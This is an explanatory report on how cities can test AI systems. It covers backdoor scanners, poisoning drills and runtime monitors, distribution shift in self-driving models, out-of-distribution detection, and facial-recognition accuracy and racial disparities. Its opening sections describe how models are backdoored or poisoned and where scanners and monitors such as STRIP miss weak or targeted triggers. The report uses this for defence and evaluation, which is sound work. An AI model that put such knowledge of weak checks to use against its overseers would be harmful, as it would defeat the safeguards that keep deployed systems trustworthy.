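False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can develop something like a backdoor on their own. If most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural" trojans, and a scanner can wrongly flag one as sabotage. The difference may not matter much to a city. If a certain advertisement on a bus shelter stops the model from detecting the people next to it, the city has to fix the model whether or not anyone planned the flaw.

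Even a fairly accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models it would flag about 51, and only about one of those would have a backdoor. A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate the model and its supplier further, but it doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

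Scanning techniques that worked on image models also often failed on language models, and many scanners were very sensitive to details such as how long the developers had trained the model. A buyer should ask for results on models like its own. Such results may be hard to find for gunshot detectors, because Reese and colleagues list audio among the areas that TrojAI left for future work.

Most cities will also have only one model to check and no similar models to compare it with. One of the more successful methods for this case trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect one and looks for statistical differences between them, which tend to appear when the original is poisoned. Combining scanners from different teams also beat combining several from the same team, although the benefits were less consistent on another set of held-out models. If the stakes justify two scanners, it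 is probably better to get them from different developers.

Removing a detected backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. The methods in TrojAI reduced the threat but couldn't guarantee a clean model. More training on clean data may not be enough either. Souly and colleagues found that it weakened one of their backdoors only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. The safer response is to return to an earlier version with sound records, or to train a new model without the suspect data. Both are possible only if the operator has kept the old versions and knows which data went into each.

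### Drills with planted poison

An operator can test its checks by poisoning a copy of its own training data. The National Academies committee proposes a similar test for monitoring software, in which testers use a simulated backdoor attack to make a model fail and see whether the monitor detects it. The same idea works for label audits and scanners. Someone outside the data team plants a harmless backdoor in a copy of the training set, on computers with no connection to the live system. The team then runs its normal checks on that copy and several clean ones without knowing which is which. The clean copies are needed to show whether the team also flags data that hasn't been poisoned.

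When the drill ends, the operator deletes the poisoned data and model, and uses the fingerprints to confirm that neither has reached the live system.

A drill can expose failures that have little to do with algorithms, such as an alert that went to someone who had left the organisation. It also lets the operator estimate the team's detection rate. If the team finds all of 20 planted backdoors, the operator can be 95% confident that it would catch more than about 86% of similar ones. But a real attacker might use something quite different. Given TrojAI's experience, at least some of the planted backdoors should be designed to work only part of the time. Operators with more at stake can hire outsiders to design the attacks, as the US defence research agency DARPA does for military AI in its SABER programme.

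### Monitoring the system in service

A runtime monitor checks a system's output during operation and intervenes when the output goes outside set limits. For example, if the crossing cameras detected no pedestrians for 20 minutes at a normally busy crossing, the monitor might return the signals to fixed timings. This would catch a dirty lens as well as an attack that makes the cameras fail generally.

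Monitoring the system's output would miss an attack that affects one person. When a police camera fails to match a wanted man because of his sunglasses, the output looks normal, since almost everyone who walks past goes unmatched.

Other monitors look for a trigger in the input. STRIP, one of the methods that Reese and colleagues review, blends each incoming image with several unrelated ones. This tends to change the model's answer for an ordinary image, but not for one with a strong trigger, because the trigger overrides everything else in the picture. STRIP may therefore do worse against a weak trigger. It also has to run the model several times for every image.

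Another option is to compare different sensors. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the US research institute RAND, that a printed pattern that fools a camera would not fool radar. But several sensors help only if the software combines them sensibly. The study gives the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, though no attack was involved. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software reclassified her at least six times. Each time, it discarded its record of her movements, so it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. A monitor should treat disagreement between sensors, or between one moment and the next, as a reason to slow down.

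### How likely an attack is

Whether a city should pay for all of these checks depends partly on how likely an attack is. Zhang and colleagues argued that attacks designed to hide objects from military AI are less of a threat than the academic literature implies, because many are impractical outside a laboratory. They fixed printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patterns had cut the detection rate to nearly zero in digital tests, but in the desert their effect depended heavily on the drone's height and disappeared above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer make out the pattern. An attacker trying to hide from a distant aircraft would plausibly need a pattern the size of a football field.

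Simple attacks sometimes did more damage than sophisticated ones. A system for identifying speakers was 82% accurate on normal recordings. Adding carefully computed noise reduced its accuracy to 70%, while lowering the sampling rate of the recording reduced it to 32%. Some attacks were also easy to counter. Simulated metal reflectors on vehicles cut a radar model's score from 57% to 32%, but retraining the model on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%.

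The RAND experiments tested evasion, so they provide only indirect evidence about poisoning. Backdoors share one limit with evasion attacks, because a camera has to capture the trigger clearly for it to work. But that is easier in a city, where a car's camera may pass within a few metres of a sign. Repeated views may also offer less protection there. Zhang and colleagues estimated that even if an attack worked on 99% of video frames, the system would correctly identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track it from the air. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 44 metres in that time and could already be in the junction before its system reads the sign correctly.

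The National Academies committee concluded that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal protections. An attacker can poison a public image collection without such access, but the poisoned examples must survive the developer's data cleaning. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that the number of examples needed may be a smaller obstacle than people had assumed, at least for text, but their experiments did not test how hard it would be to get those examples into a real company's data.

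Reese and colleagues are more worried than the RAND team and call the threat "real and strategic". Much of their evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations, which show that an attack is possible but not how often anyone tries one. The incidents in their discussion of insiders are mostly thefts of code and trade secrets. The closest to poisoning is the case of an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by changing code. None of these is a confirmed poisoning of a deployed city system. Confirmed cases would be a poor guide to the true number anyway, because a change to the training data may leave no forensic trace, as Fricke and Townsend-Drake warned.

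Because the likelihood of a poisoning attack is so uncertain, a city should start with checks that are useful even if no attack occurs. Good records and signatures also help with ordinary break-ins, and label audits and a trusted comparison model help find honest mistakes. Poisoning scanners and drills are easier to justify where someone could benefit from a single missed detection, such as by a weapon scanner at a stadium entrance or a camera used to find a wanted person.

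Systems that retrain on public input deserve extra care because an attacker can reach them easily. The operator can hold new data back for screening, limit how much any one contributor can influence the model, and test every new version on the protected test set before release. These checks delay updates. While an operator spends two weeks screening new street images, it is still running a model that hasn't learned the new road layout.

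## Measuring performance when the city differs from the training data

An operator can tolerate a slow update if the old model still works reasonably well on the changed street. To find out, the operator has to measure, ideally in advance, how much performance falls when conditions change.

### Three kinds of shift

The input, such as a camera image, is x, and the correct answer, such as "pedestrian", is y. The distribution p(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer for a given image. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three kinds of distribution shift by which of these probabilities changes.

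In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a detector trained on daytime pictures might be used at night. A person in a dark coat is still a pedestrian, but dark pictures are much more common than they were in training.

In label shift, p(y), the frequency of each kind of object, changes while p(x|y), the way each kind looks, stays the same. When a city introduces rental scooters, their riders might go from 1% of road users to 10%. A model that was already poor at recognising them will now have a lower overall score, even though it recognises each kind of road user as well as before. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a class that was missing from training altogether. That case is harder than a change in p(y) alone, because a model without a "scooter" category cannot give the right answer.

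In concept shift, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. Suppose a city bans right turns on red without putting up new signs. The junctions look the same as before, but at a red light the correct answer to "may the car turn right?" has changed from yes to no.

Each shift needs a different fix. More night pictures should help when the lighting changes. When the mix of road users changes, it may be enough to adjust the alert threshold or give scooter riders more weight in training. When the labelling rule changes, adding pictures labelled under the old rule would make things worse, so somebody has to relabel them. A move to another city usually brings all three shifts together. A car moved from Boston to Singapore would face different light and buildings, a different mix of vehicles, and traffic that keeps to the left.

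### Predicting the score in a new city

Suppose that a pedestrian detector is right 98% of the time on clear days and 70% of the time on rainy nights. In a city where 90% of the driving is on clear days and 10% on rainy nights, its overall score is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%.

In a wetter city with a 60/40 mix, it is

0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70% = 86.8%.

The detector performs as well as before in each condition, so the entire 8.4-point drop comes from the change in the mix of conditions. An operator could predict this drop from weather records and ride schedules before filming any streets.

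Suppose the operator tests the detector in the wetter city and it scores 80%. The mix of conditions doesn't explain the remaining 6.8 points, so accuracy must have fallen in at least one of the two conditions. If clear days are still at 98%, accuracy on rainy nights must have fallen to 53%, perhaps because the streets there have more reflective signs. If rainy nights are still at 70%, accuracy on clear days must have fallen to about 87%, which suggests a problem with the city itself, such as unfamiliar clothing or road layouts. The operator has to score the two conditions separately to find out where accuracy fell.

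The test also needs enough independent images to distinguish a real fall in performance from chance. With 1,000 images, a system whose true score is 86.8% would usually score within about two points of that, so a result of 80% would indicate a real fall. With 100 images, the margin is more than six points, and 80% would be borderline. Video frames filmed seconds apart show nearly the same scene, so 1,000 of them may provide far less information than 1,000 independent images.

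Overall accuracy can match the prediction even when accuracy under particular conditions has changed. If accuracy fell to 94% on clear days and rose to 76% on rainy nights, the overall figure would still be 86.8%.

A system with a lower average collision rate than another can have a higher rate in some types of scene. *RoCA* (2025) compares driving planners on nuScenes, a public dataset of recordings from Boston and Singapore. On the full validation set, the collision rate was 0.28% for the planner AD-MLP and 0.45% for the planner UniAD. On a targeted subset of scenes, AD-MLP's rate was 1.40%, about three times UniAD's 0.47%.

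### Why a random split overstates performance

A random split inflates a model's test score because the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*. They took about 45,000 traffic scenes from a dataset published by Waymo and trained five models to predict the paths of road users. They chose the test scenes in four different ways, each time using 70% of the scenes for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

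The main error measure is the distance between the road user's actual endpoint and the closest of six predicted endpoints, plus a penalty if the model gave that path a low probability. A "collision" is a predicted path that comes too close to another road user's actual path, not a physical crash. The table shows the average change from validation scenes, which resemble the training data, to test scenes.

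| How the researchers chose the test scenes | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Highest scores for safety relevance | +9.3% | +25.6% |
| Unfamiliar road layouts | +11.3% | −5.4% |
| Most irrelevant road users, who were then deleted | +19.6% | −21.9% |

The random split would have led a developer to expect almost no loss in performance on new scenes. In the last row, human annotators had marked the road users who didn't affect the car's behaviour. Deleting these road users should not have changed the correct prediction, but the path error rose by a fifth. The collision rate may have fallen simply because there were fewer road users to hit.

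The models predicted paths less accurately on the unfamiliar layouts. These were mostly long, straight roads with few crossings, which people might consider easier than the dense junctions in the training set.

Some of the other increases probably reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. Scenes where several vehicles cross the car's path are hard to predict even for a model that has trained on many of them. To separate the two effects, testers could add some of these scenes to a second model's training data and compare both models on the rest. The researchers trained each model only once per split, so the smaller differences could be partly due to chance.

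Percentage changes can mislead too. On the safety-relevant scenes, the collision rate of AutoBot, a small model, rose by 45%, the largest increase of any model. But that was a rise from 2.2% to 3.2%, while Wayformer, the model with the most accurate paths, ended at 6.6%. An operator should base its pass mark on the error rate in the new conditions and use the size of the drop in performance to decide what to investigate.

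### What to hold out instead

The alternative to a random split is to keep back a whole block of data that differs from the rest in a way the operator expects to encounter:

- A held-out city tests whether the model can cope with new road layouts, signs and driving habits. A large operator can hold out several cities in turn. A small one may have only districts, which will share the same climate and traffic laws.
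- A held-out season tests the model on snow, low winter sun or bare trees. It requires at least a year of recordings, and one mild winter is a poor guide to a severe one.
- A held-out sensor set-up tests what happens when the operator buys a new vehicle or moves a camera. All the recordings from one set-up have to stay out of training.
- A held-out later period comes closest to what happens after release, because developers always train on the past and deploy in the future. Leaving a gap of a few weeks between the training and test periods prevents the same roadworks from appearing in both.

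If developers adjust the model based on results from the held-out city and test there again, that city has become validation data. After a successful test, they will often want to retrain on data from all the cities, since more variety usually helps. If they do, the test score applies only to the earlier version, and no unseen city is left for testing the new one.

### Driving in an unseen city

Many published scores for driving models come from the nuScenes dataset, whose standard training and test sets both include scenes from Boston and Singapore. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data by city instead, training an object detector only on scenes from Singapore and testing it on scenes from Boston. It scored 10.2 out of 100 on average precision, which rewards finding objects in the right places without false detections.

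They then used unlabelled Boston footage to generate artificial training images that kept Singapore's road layouts but imitated Boston's appearance. This raised the score to 13.1. Images generated using descriptions of Singapore instead of Boston raised it only to 11.2, so imitating the new city's appearance helped. Filming a city before launch is therefore useful even without labelling the footage. But 13.1 out of 100 is still poor, so imitating Boston's appearance didn't solve the problem.

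*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a model called SparseDrive on Boston recordings and tested its planning in three districts of Singapore. The test measured path error, the average distance between the model's planned path and the route that the human driver took.

| Test area | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
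| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The path error roughly doubled, while the collision rate rose at least tenfold. Queenstown and One-North had almost the same path error, but One-North's collision rate was more than four times as high. A city that approved the system after a trial in Queenstown could see far more collisions a few districts away. Letting the model adjust itself during the test recovered only 10% to 36% of the lost path accuracy, and a model that keeps changing is no longer quite the one the evaluators tested.

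These tests replay recordings, so a bad plan never changes what the car encounters next. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani et al., 2026) used a simulator in which the car's actions affect what happens next. A driving policy trained on Boston drivers reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenarios. Copies of the policy then practised against each other in a simulator built from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density. This raised the success rate to over 90% without using any recordings of Singapore drivers.

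The policy in this experiment received the positions of lanes and nearby vehicles as data instead of images, so unfamiliar buildings and light can't explain the 42%. Most of the problem seems to have been the road layout and the side of the road that traffic drives on, both of which an operator can learn from a map. However, each scenario lasted nine seconds and success meant getting close enough to a goal point before time ran out, so the 90% doesn't measure safety.

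More data from the same places may help less than data from new ones. In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, Jaiswal (2026) trained models to give driving scenes a "surprise" score, which is lower when a scene is easier for the model to predict. On scenes from Miami and Austin, models trained on 63,000 scenes from two collections had an average score of 0.228. Models trained on the same number of scenes from only one of the collections, which covers Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore, averaged 0.273. Training on 200,000 scenes from the other collection alone gave 0.264, so tripling the data did not make up for the lack of variety. This is a single author's result and it measures surprise, not driving performance, but it is a good reason to film in many places before collecting a lot of footage in any one of them.

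### Changing the sensors and the vehicle

A new vehicle can cause a shift from the training data even on a familiar street. The RoboSense 2025 competition, which had 143 registered teams, tested this and several other changes. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

In one track, teams had to detect objects using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, with the sensors moved to positions absent from the training data. The organisers' baseline detector had an average precision of 0.605, and the winning entry reached 0.784. Much of the loss from moving a sensor therefore seems avoidable. According to the report, methods such as training on varied sensor positions contributed to the improvement.

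The ranking depended on average precision, which ignores speed. The winner's estimates of objects' speed were off by an average of 2.6 metres per second, slightly worse than the baseline. The runner-up had almost the same precision, at 0.765, but a speed error of only 0.6 metres per second. The runner-up would probably be the better choice for a taxi that has to judge whether a cyclist will reach the junction first.

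Another track moved detectors from cars to drones and four-legged robots without labelled examples from the new machines. On the robots, the winner scored 64 out of 100 for detecting cars when a predicted box had to overlap the real car by half. When the required overlap was 70%, the score fell to 25. The detector could often tell that a car was there but not exactly where it was, which a delivery robot on a narrow pavement needs to know. The report gives two different baseline scores for cars on this task, so it is unclear how much the winner improved on the baseline.

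A third track tested models that answer written questions about driving scenes, using images degraded by effects such as blur and bad weather. The winning system beat the baseline overall and identified the type of image damage every time. However, it correctly answered only 53% of multiple-choice questions about what was in the scene, compared with 79% for the baseline. A system can evidently recognise that its camera image is degraded and still misidentify what the image shows.

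### Fog, darkness and a parked ambulance

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, NIST, February 2026) tested combinations of bad conditions by simulating a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. Five object detectors each estimated the probability that a stop sign was in view. To pass, their average estimate had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and not drop below that afterward.

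The first round covered 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, from a clear view to a heavily camouflaged sign. A second round of 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather and more obstacles, including trees, graffiti and altered signs. Of the weather conditions, fog and a low sun reduced performance the most. The table gives some of the individual cases the researchers describe.

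| Conditions | Average confidence at the stopping distance | Where it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, sign in full view | Above 0.75 | Before the stopping distance |
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | Below 13.6 m |
| Rainy night, with the ambulance | About 0 | About 12.6 m |
| Cloudy night with some rain and fog, with the ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Clear day, altered sign | About 0.40 | Steadily only from about 8 m |
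| Altered sign, thick fog, low sun | About 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In the ambulance cases, most of the delay came from the ambulance. Night, rain and fog added one or two metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in about a seventh of a second or less. With the altered sign, by contrast, fog and a low sun reduced the confidence at the stopping distance from poor to almost nothing. To tell whether the combination was worse than its parts, testers would also need a run with an ordinary sign in the same fog and light.

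Confidence was also unstable. On the rainy night it climbed to 0.68 at 16.6 metres from the sign and dropped to 0.55 three metres later. A car that had begun to brake might then release the brakes. Testers should therefore score the whole approach, since confidence in a single frame may be unusually high or low.

The pass mark was too generous in the wet. The study calculates stopping distance as

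sr/3.6 + s²/(250f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction of the road. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, this gives about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The researchers used the dry distance for every simulated run, including the downpours. On a wet road the car would have had to detect the sign about twice as far away.

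The tests also included two runs with a real car, in which a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 about ten metres from the sign, then recovered just before the stopping distance. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign, and the average confidence stayed near zero until the car was already too close to stop comfortably.

The study can't be used to estimate how often driverless taxis miss stop signs. The published cases are selected examples, the detectors were trained on general photographs, the simulated weather was simplified, and the tests left out the maps and lidar that a robotaxi might also use. An operator could still use the study's method to test its own system, with the correct stopping distance for each road surface.

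### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No set of held-out tests will cover every situation that can arise in a city, so developers also try to make the system recognise inputs unlike its training data. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection.

The detector gives each input a score for how unusual it is. One simple method gives a higher score when the model assigns a low probability to its top answer. Another measures how far the input is from the training examples. A third uses a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images. If it rebuilds an image badly, the image is probably unfamiliar. The operator sets a threshold, and any input that scores above it triggers a response, such as slowing down or calling remote assistance.

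Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the model from separate ones wrapped around it. A built-in detector needs less computing, but its performance is tied to that of the model it is meant to check. A separate detector checks the model more independently, but often has to be designed for that particular model.

Choosing a detection threshold means trading missed hazards against false alerts. As an invented example, suppose a car checks the scene once a second during a ten-hour shift, or 36,000 times. At one threshold, the detector might catch 95% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flag 1% of familiar ones. Each car would then raise about 360 false alerts a day, and a fleet that stopped for each of them would block traffic. At a stricter threshold, the detector might wrongly flag only 0.01% of familiar scenes, or about four a day, but catch just 70% of unfamiliar ones. An operator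 should demand the real figures. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing the requirement as a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate.

The operator can reduce this trade-off by using two thresholds, so that a mildly unusual scene might make the car slow down and only a very unusual one would make it stop. Combining scores over several seconds can also help distinguish a brief anomaly, such as a plastic bag blowing past the camera, from a lasting one, such as a dirty lens. Hodge and colleagues note that most of the methods they describe don't account for how long an anomaly lasts.

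Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some failures. In concept shift, p(x) doesn't change, so the images contain nothing unusual to detect. The junction where the city has banned right turns on red would get a normal score, and the car would turn. A model can also have learned something wrong about a scene that was common in training. Detectors based on disagreement between models can miss errors that the models share. In the 25 mph run with the real car, the five models' agreement would have looked reassuring, although all of them had missed the sign.

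Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, in which errors in the training labels reduced performance overall. Many of the methods couldn't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that the model had misclassified. The label audits that guard against poisoning should therefore improve these detectors as well.

The detector needs its own held-out tests. If developers set the threshold using pictures of fog, a good result on more fog is weak evidence that the detector will respond well to a burst water main or a street parade.

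### Whether artificial corruptions predict failures on real streets

Filming real fog and snow is slow, so developers often add artificial versions to clear images. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that do well on artificially corrupted images also do well on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They scored many models on 15 artificial corruptions and on the real photographs. The models all label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, and were trained on the same clear images.

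Across all the corruptions, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship. Individual conditions varied much more:

| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Scores in artificial frost predicted scores in real fog better than scores in artificial fog did. Based on squared correlations, artificial fog scores accounted for only about 12% of the variation in real fog scores, and brightness scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in night scores.

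Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real bad weather when comparing models, and that developers don't need to photograph the real thing. The first claim is reasonable for an average over many conditions, but the second seems too strong given their own results for fog and night. Those conditions also did the most damage in the NIST simulations, so a harbour city with frequent fog should film real fog.

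A high correlation also doesn't measure how much performance drops in real conditions. If every model scored 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow, the ranking would be the same and the correlation could still be perfect. An operator can use the artificial test to choose between two models, but needs real images to decide whether either is good enough to deploy.

Corruption tests also cover only part of what goes wrong on a street, because they only make an ordinary scene harder to see. Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the floodwater and drove on, so a clearer picture might not have helped. The freeway failures involved lanes closed by roadworks, and adding blur or fog to pictures of an open freeway would not produce a closed lane. Finding that weakness would have required testing on scenes with cones, from construction zones that the developers had kept out of training.

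## Testing systems that scan crowds for faces, weapons and gunshots

Testing facial recognition in a crowd requires ground truth, meaning the true identities of people whom no observer can identify. Gunshot and weapon detectors are similarly hard to test when a bang leaves no trace or nobody opens a bag. Evaluators can create ground truth themselves or rely on what police happen to record, and this choice can change their conclusions about a product.

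### From a passing face to a police stop

Live facial recognition starts with a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's list covers about 17,000 people and consists mainly of custody photographs, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The software converts each photograph into a template, a set of numbers describing the face. When someone walks past the camera, the software makes a template of their face and compares it with every template on the list.

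Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the highest score reaches a threshold the police have set, the system raises an alert. An officer checks the match by eye before colleagues approach the person.

Each supplier scores the similarity of two faces on its own scale, and the score is not the probability that they belong to the same person. Essex Police once wrote that it would set its Corsight system "at 0.6 or above" to keep false alerts even across demographic groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from a test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Corsight's scale runs to 100, and Essex was using a threshold of 55.

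Evaluators measure the detection rate, which is the share of watchlisted passers-by whom the system correctly flags, and the false alert rate, which is the share of other passers-by whom it wrongly flags. Lowering the match threshold raises both rates. A longer watchlist also raises the false alert rate, because the software compares each passer-by with more faces.

### Placing volunteers in a real crowd

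The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the NEC facial recognition software used by police in London and South Wales. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the laboratory created its own ground truth. In the summer of 2022, about 400 volunteers, including actors and police cadets, mingled with the public at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Each wore a barcoded badge, which staff scanned whenever the volunteer walked past the cameras. This produced about 4,000 passes by people whose identity the evaluators knew.

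The laboratory ran the footage through the software twice. In one run, the watchlist contained the volunteers' photographs and 178,000 custody photographs of other people, and the laboratory counted how often the software recognised the volunteers. In the other, it removed the volunteers' photographs, so any alert on a volunteer was false. It ignored alerts on the rest of the crowd, roughly 132,000 people, because it could not tell which were correct.

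The test used a watchlist of 178,000 photographs, which made rare errors measurable. With a watchlist of 10,000, 4,000 passes would probably have produced one false alert or none. The larger watchlist gave each volunteer 17.8 times as many chances to resemble a stranger. At NEC's default threshold of 0.6, the detection rate was 89% and the software raised 12 false alerts, or 0.30% of passes. Dividing by 17.8 gives a false alert rate of 0.017%, or about one in 6,000, for a watchlist of 10,000. For a watchlist of 1,000, the rate is about one in 60,000.

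These two false alert rates are therefore extrapolations from 12 events. The 12 came from only seven people, so they weren't quite independent. Even if they had been, the true rate for the longer list could plausibly lie anywhere between one in 3,400 and one in 11,500.

The 89% also needs a qualification because the laboratory measured it on footage that had partly become validation data. The first results from that footage gave 85%. The laboratory then relaxed the London settings that decide which faces are clear enough to compare, and measured the improvement on the same footage.

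The system recognised volunteers less often in crowds, which a trial on a quiet morning would not have shown. When more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, it recognised volunteers on 85% of passes, compared with 91% when the street was quieter. On the busiest day it recognised 91% of people taller than 170 cm but 77% of shorter people, probably because others blocked the camera's view of them.

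In some ways, the volunteers were easier to recognise than real suspects. They had been told not to look down at their phones, and their watchlist photographs were taken that day in even lighting, whereas a police force may have only an old or blurred picture of the person it wants. In an experiment with artificial faces, *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) found that blur, low resolution and turned heads increased errors, and did so more for some racial and gender groups than for others. The highest rate of missed matches was about 20 times the highest rate of false matches. An operator's trial should therefore use photographs as poor as those on its real watchlist.

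### How many alerts are right

Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera in a day, five of them are wanted, and the system detects 90% of wanted people. On average it will raise 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 correct alerts.

At a false alert rate of one in 6,000, the other 49,995 people will trigger about 8.3 false alerts. The share of alerts that are right is

4.5 / (4.5 + 8.3) = 35%.

At one in 60,000, they will trigger about 0.83 false alerts, and the share rises to

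4.5 / (4.5 + 0.83) = 84%.

British police guidance suggests a false alert rate below one in 1,000 in most operations. A system at that limit would raise about 50 false alerts in this crowd, so only 8% of its alerts would be right.

Shortening a watchlist raises the share of alerts that are correct only if the people left on it are more likely than the others to walk past, for example because they live nearby. If police cut the list to a tenth of its length at random, false alerts would fall from 8.3 to 0.83 a day, but the expected number of wanted people in the crowd would also fall, from five to half a person a day. Correct alerts would fall from 4.5 to 0.45, and the share that are correct would stay at 35%. It would rise to 84% if the crowd still included five people a day from the shorter list.

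Raising the threshold improves the share, but the system then misses more wanted people. The table applies Mansfield's results with the original face-detection settings to the same crowd and a watchlist of 10,000.

| Threshold | Detection rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 4.7 | 32 | 13% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4.4 | 13 | 25% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 4.3 | 7 | 38% |
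| 0.62 | 82% | 4.1 | Up to 2 | 67% or more |

Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.62 removes about 30 false alerts and about 0.6 correct alerts a day. Most forces would probably accept that for ordinary warrants. During a terrorist attack, they might prefer the lower threshold, even with the extra stops.

### Racial disparities at lower thresholds

The extra false alerts at low thresholds fell disproportionately on Black volunteers. At 0.56 the software wrongly flagged 22 Black volunteers, eight Asian volunteers and three white ones, although Black volunteers made 29% of the passes and white volunteers made 45%. The difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce it. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or higher where operations allow.

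At 0.6, the imbalance was no longer statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that it had disappeared. With the final settings, the seven people wrongly flagged were three Black and four Asian volunteers. If false alerts were equally likely for everyone, the chance that none of the seven would be white is about 1.5%. That figure overstates the evidence for a disparity, because the calculation tests a pattern already visible in the results. Seven people are too few to tell whether the disparity disappeared or became harder to measure.

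Some false matches will occur at any practical threshold. The volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other. If only one twin were on a watchlist, the other could be stopped repeatedly. In February 2024 the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a watchlist photograph of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

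### Corsight's two very different scores

Essex Police began using Corsight's software on the street in August 2024. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) records that during procurement the force relied on 2022 US test results that the supplier provided. The force commissioned two independent evaluations after it had started using the software.

The National Physical Laboratory ran Corsight's software on crowd footage from 2022. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a detection rate of 89% at a threshold of 55. The false alert rate was about one in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000, and one in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800.

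Reusing the footage makes it easier to compare suppliers, since both algorithms processed the same people in the same light. However, it tests only the software, not Essex's cameras, vans or operators. The footage also came from streets in London and Cardiff on five bright summer days. Even among those days, the detection rate ranged from 84% to 93%.

The evaluation found only seven false alerts at that threshold, from three people. The published averages imply that five of the seven came from one Black woman, who triggered a false alert on about half of her ten walks. The false alert rate can therefore average one in 57,000 and still be very high for a particular person. If this woman commuted past a camera every day, police could stop her every week.

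The laboratory judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At 50 they were significant, Black women had the highest false alert rate, and the laboratory's judgment depended on the length of the watchlist. With 18,000 photographs, the rate for Black women was about one in 375, which fails the national guidance, so the laboratory judged the system not equitable. With 1,800 photographs, their rate was about one in 3,700, and the laboratory judged the same software equitable at the same threshold, although the ratio between the groups had not changed. A city that cares about the ratio as well as the number of people stopped would need a stricter criterion.

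In the other evaluation, the University of Cambridge sent 188 actors past police vans during live deployments in Chelmsford. At the same threshold of 55, the system recognised only 50.7% of people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update. The Cambridge team tested the cameras and software together under street conditions, so its figure is probably a better guide to how the system performed in Essex than the laboratory's 89%.

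A force that records 100 correct alerts would have missed about 12 wanted people at a detection rate of 89%, and about 97 at 50.7%.

### Why Essex paused

The Cambridge team also found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than people from other groups. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* quotes one of the researchers, the criminologist Matt Bland, as saying that a Black offender walking past the cameras had a greater chance of being identified. Unlike false alerts, this disparity makes enforcement uneven among people the police are looking for, because a white suspect is more likely to pass undetected.

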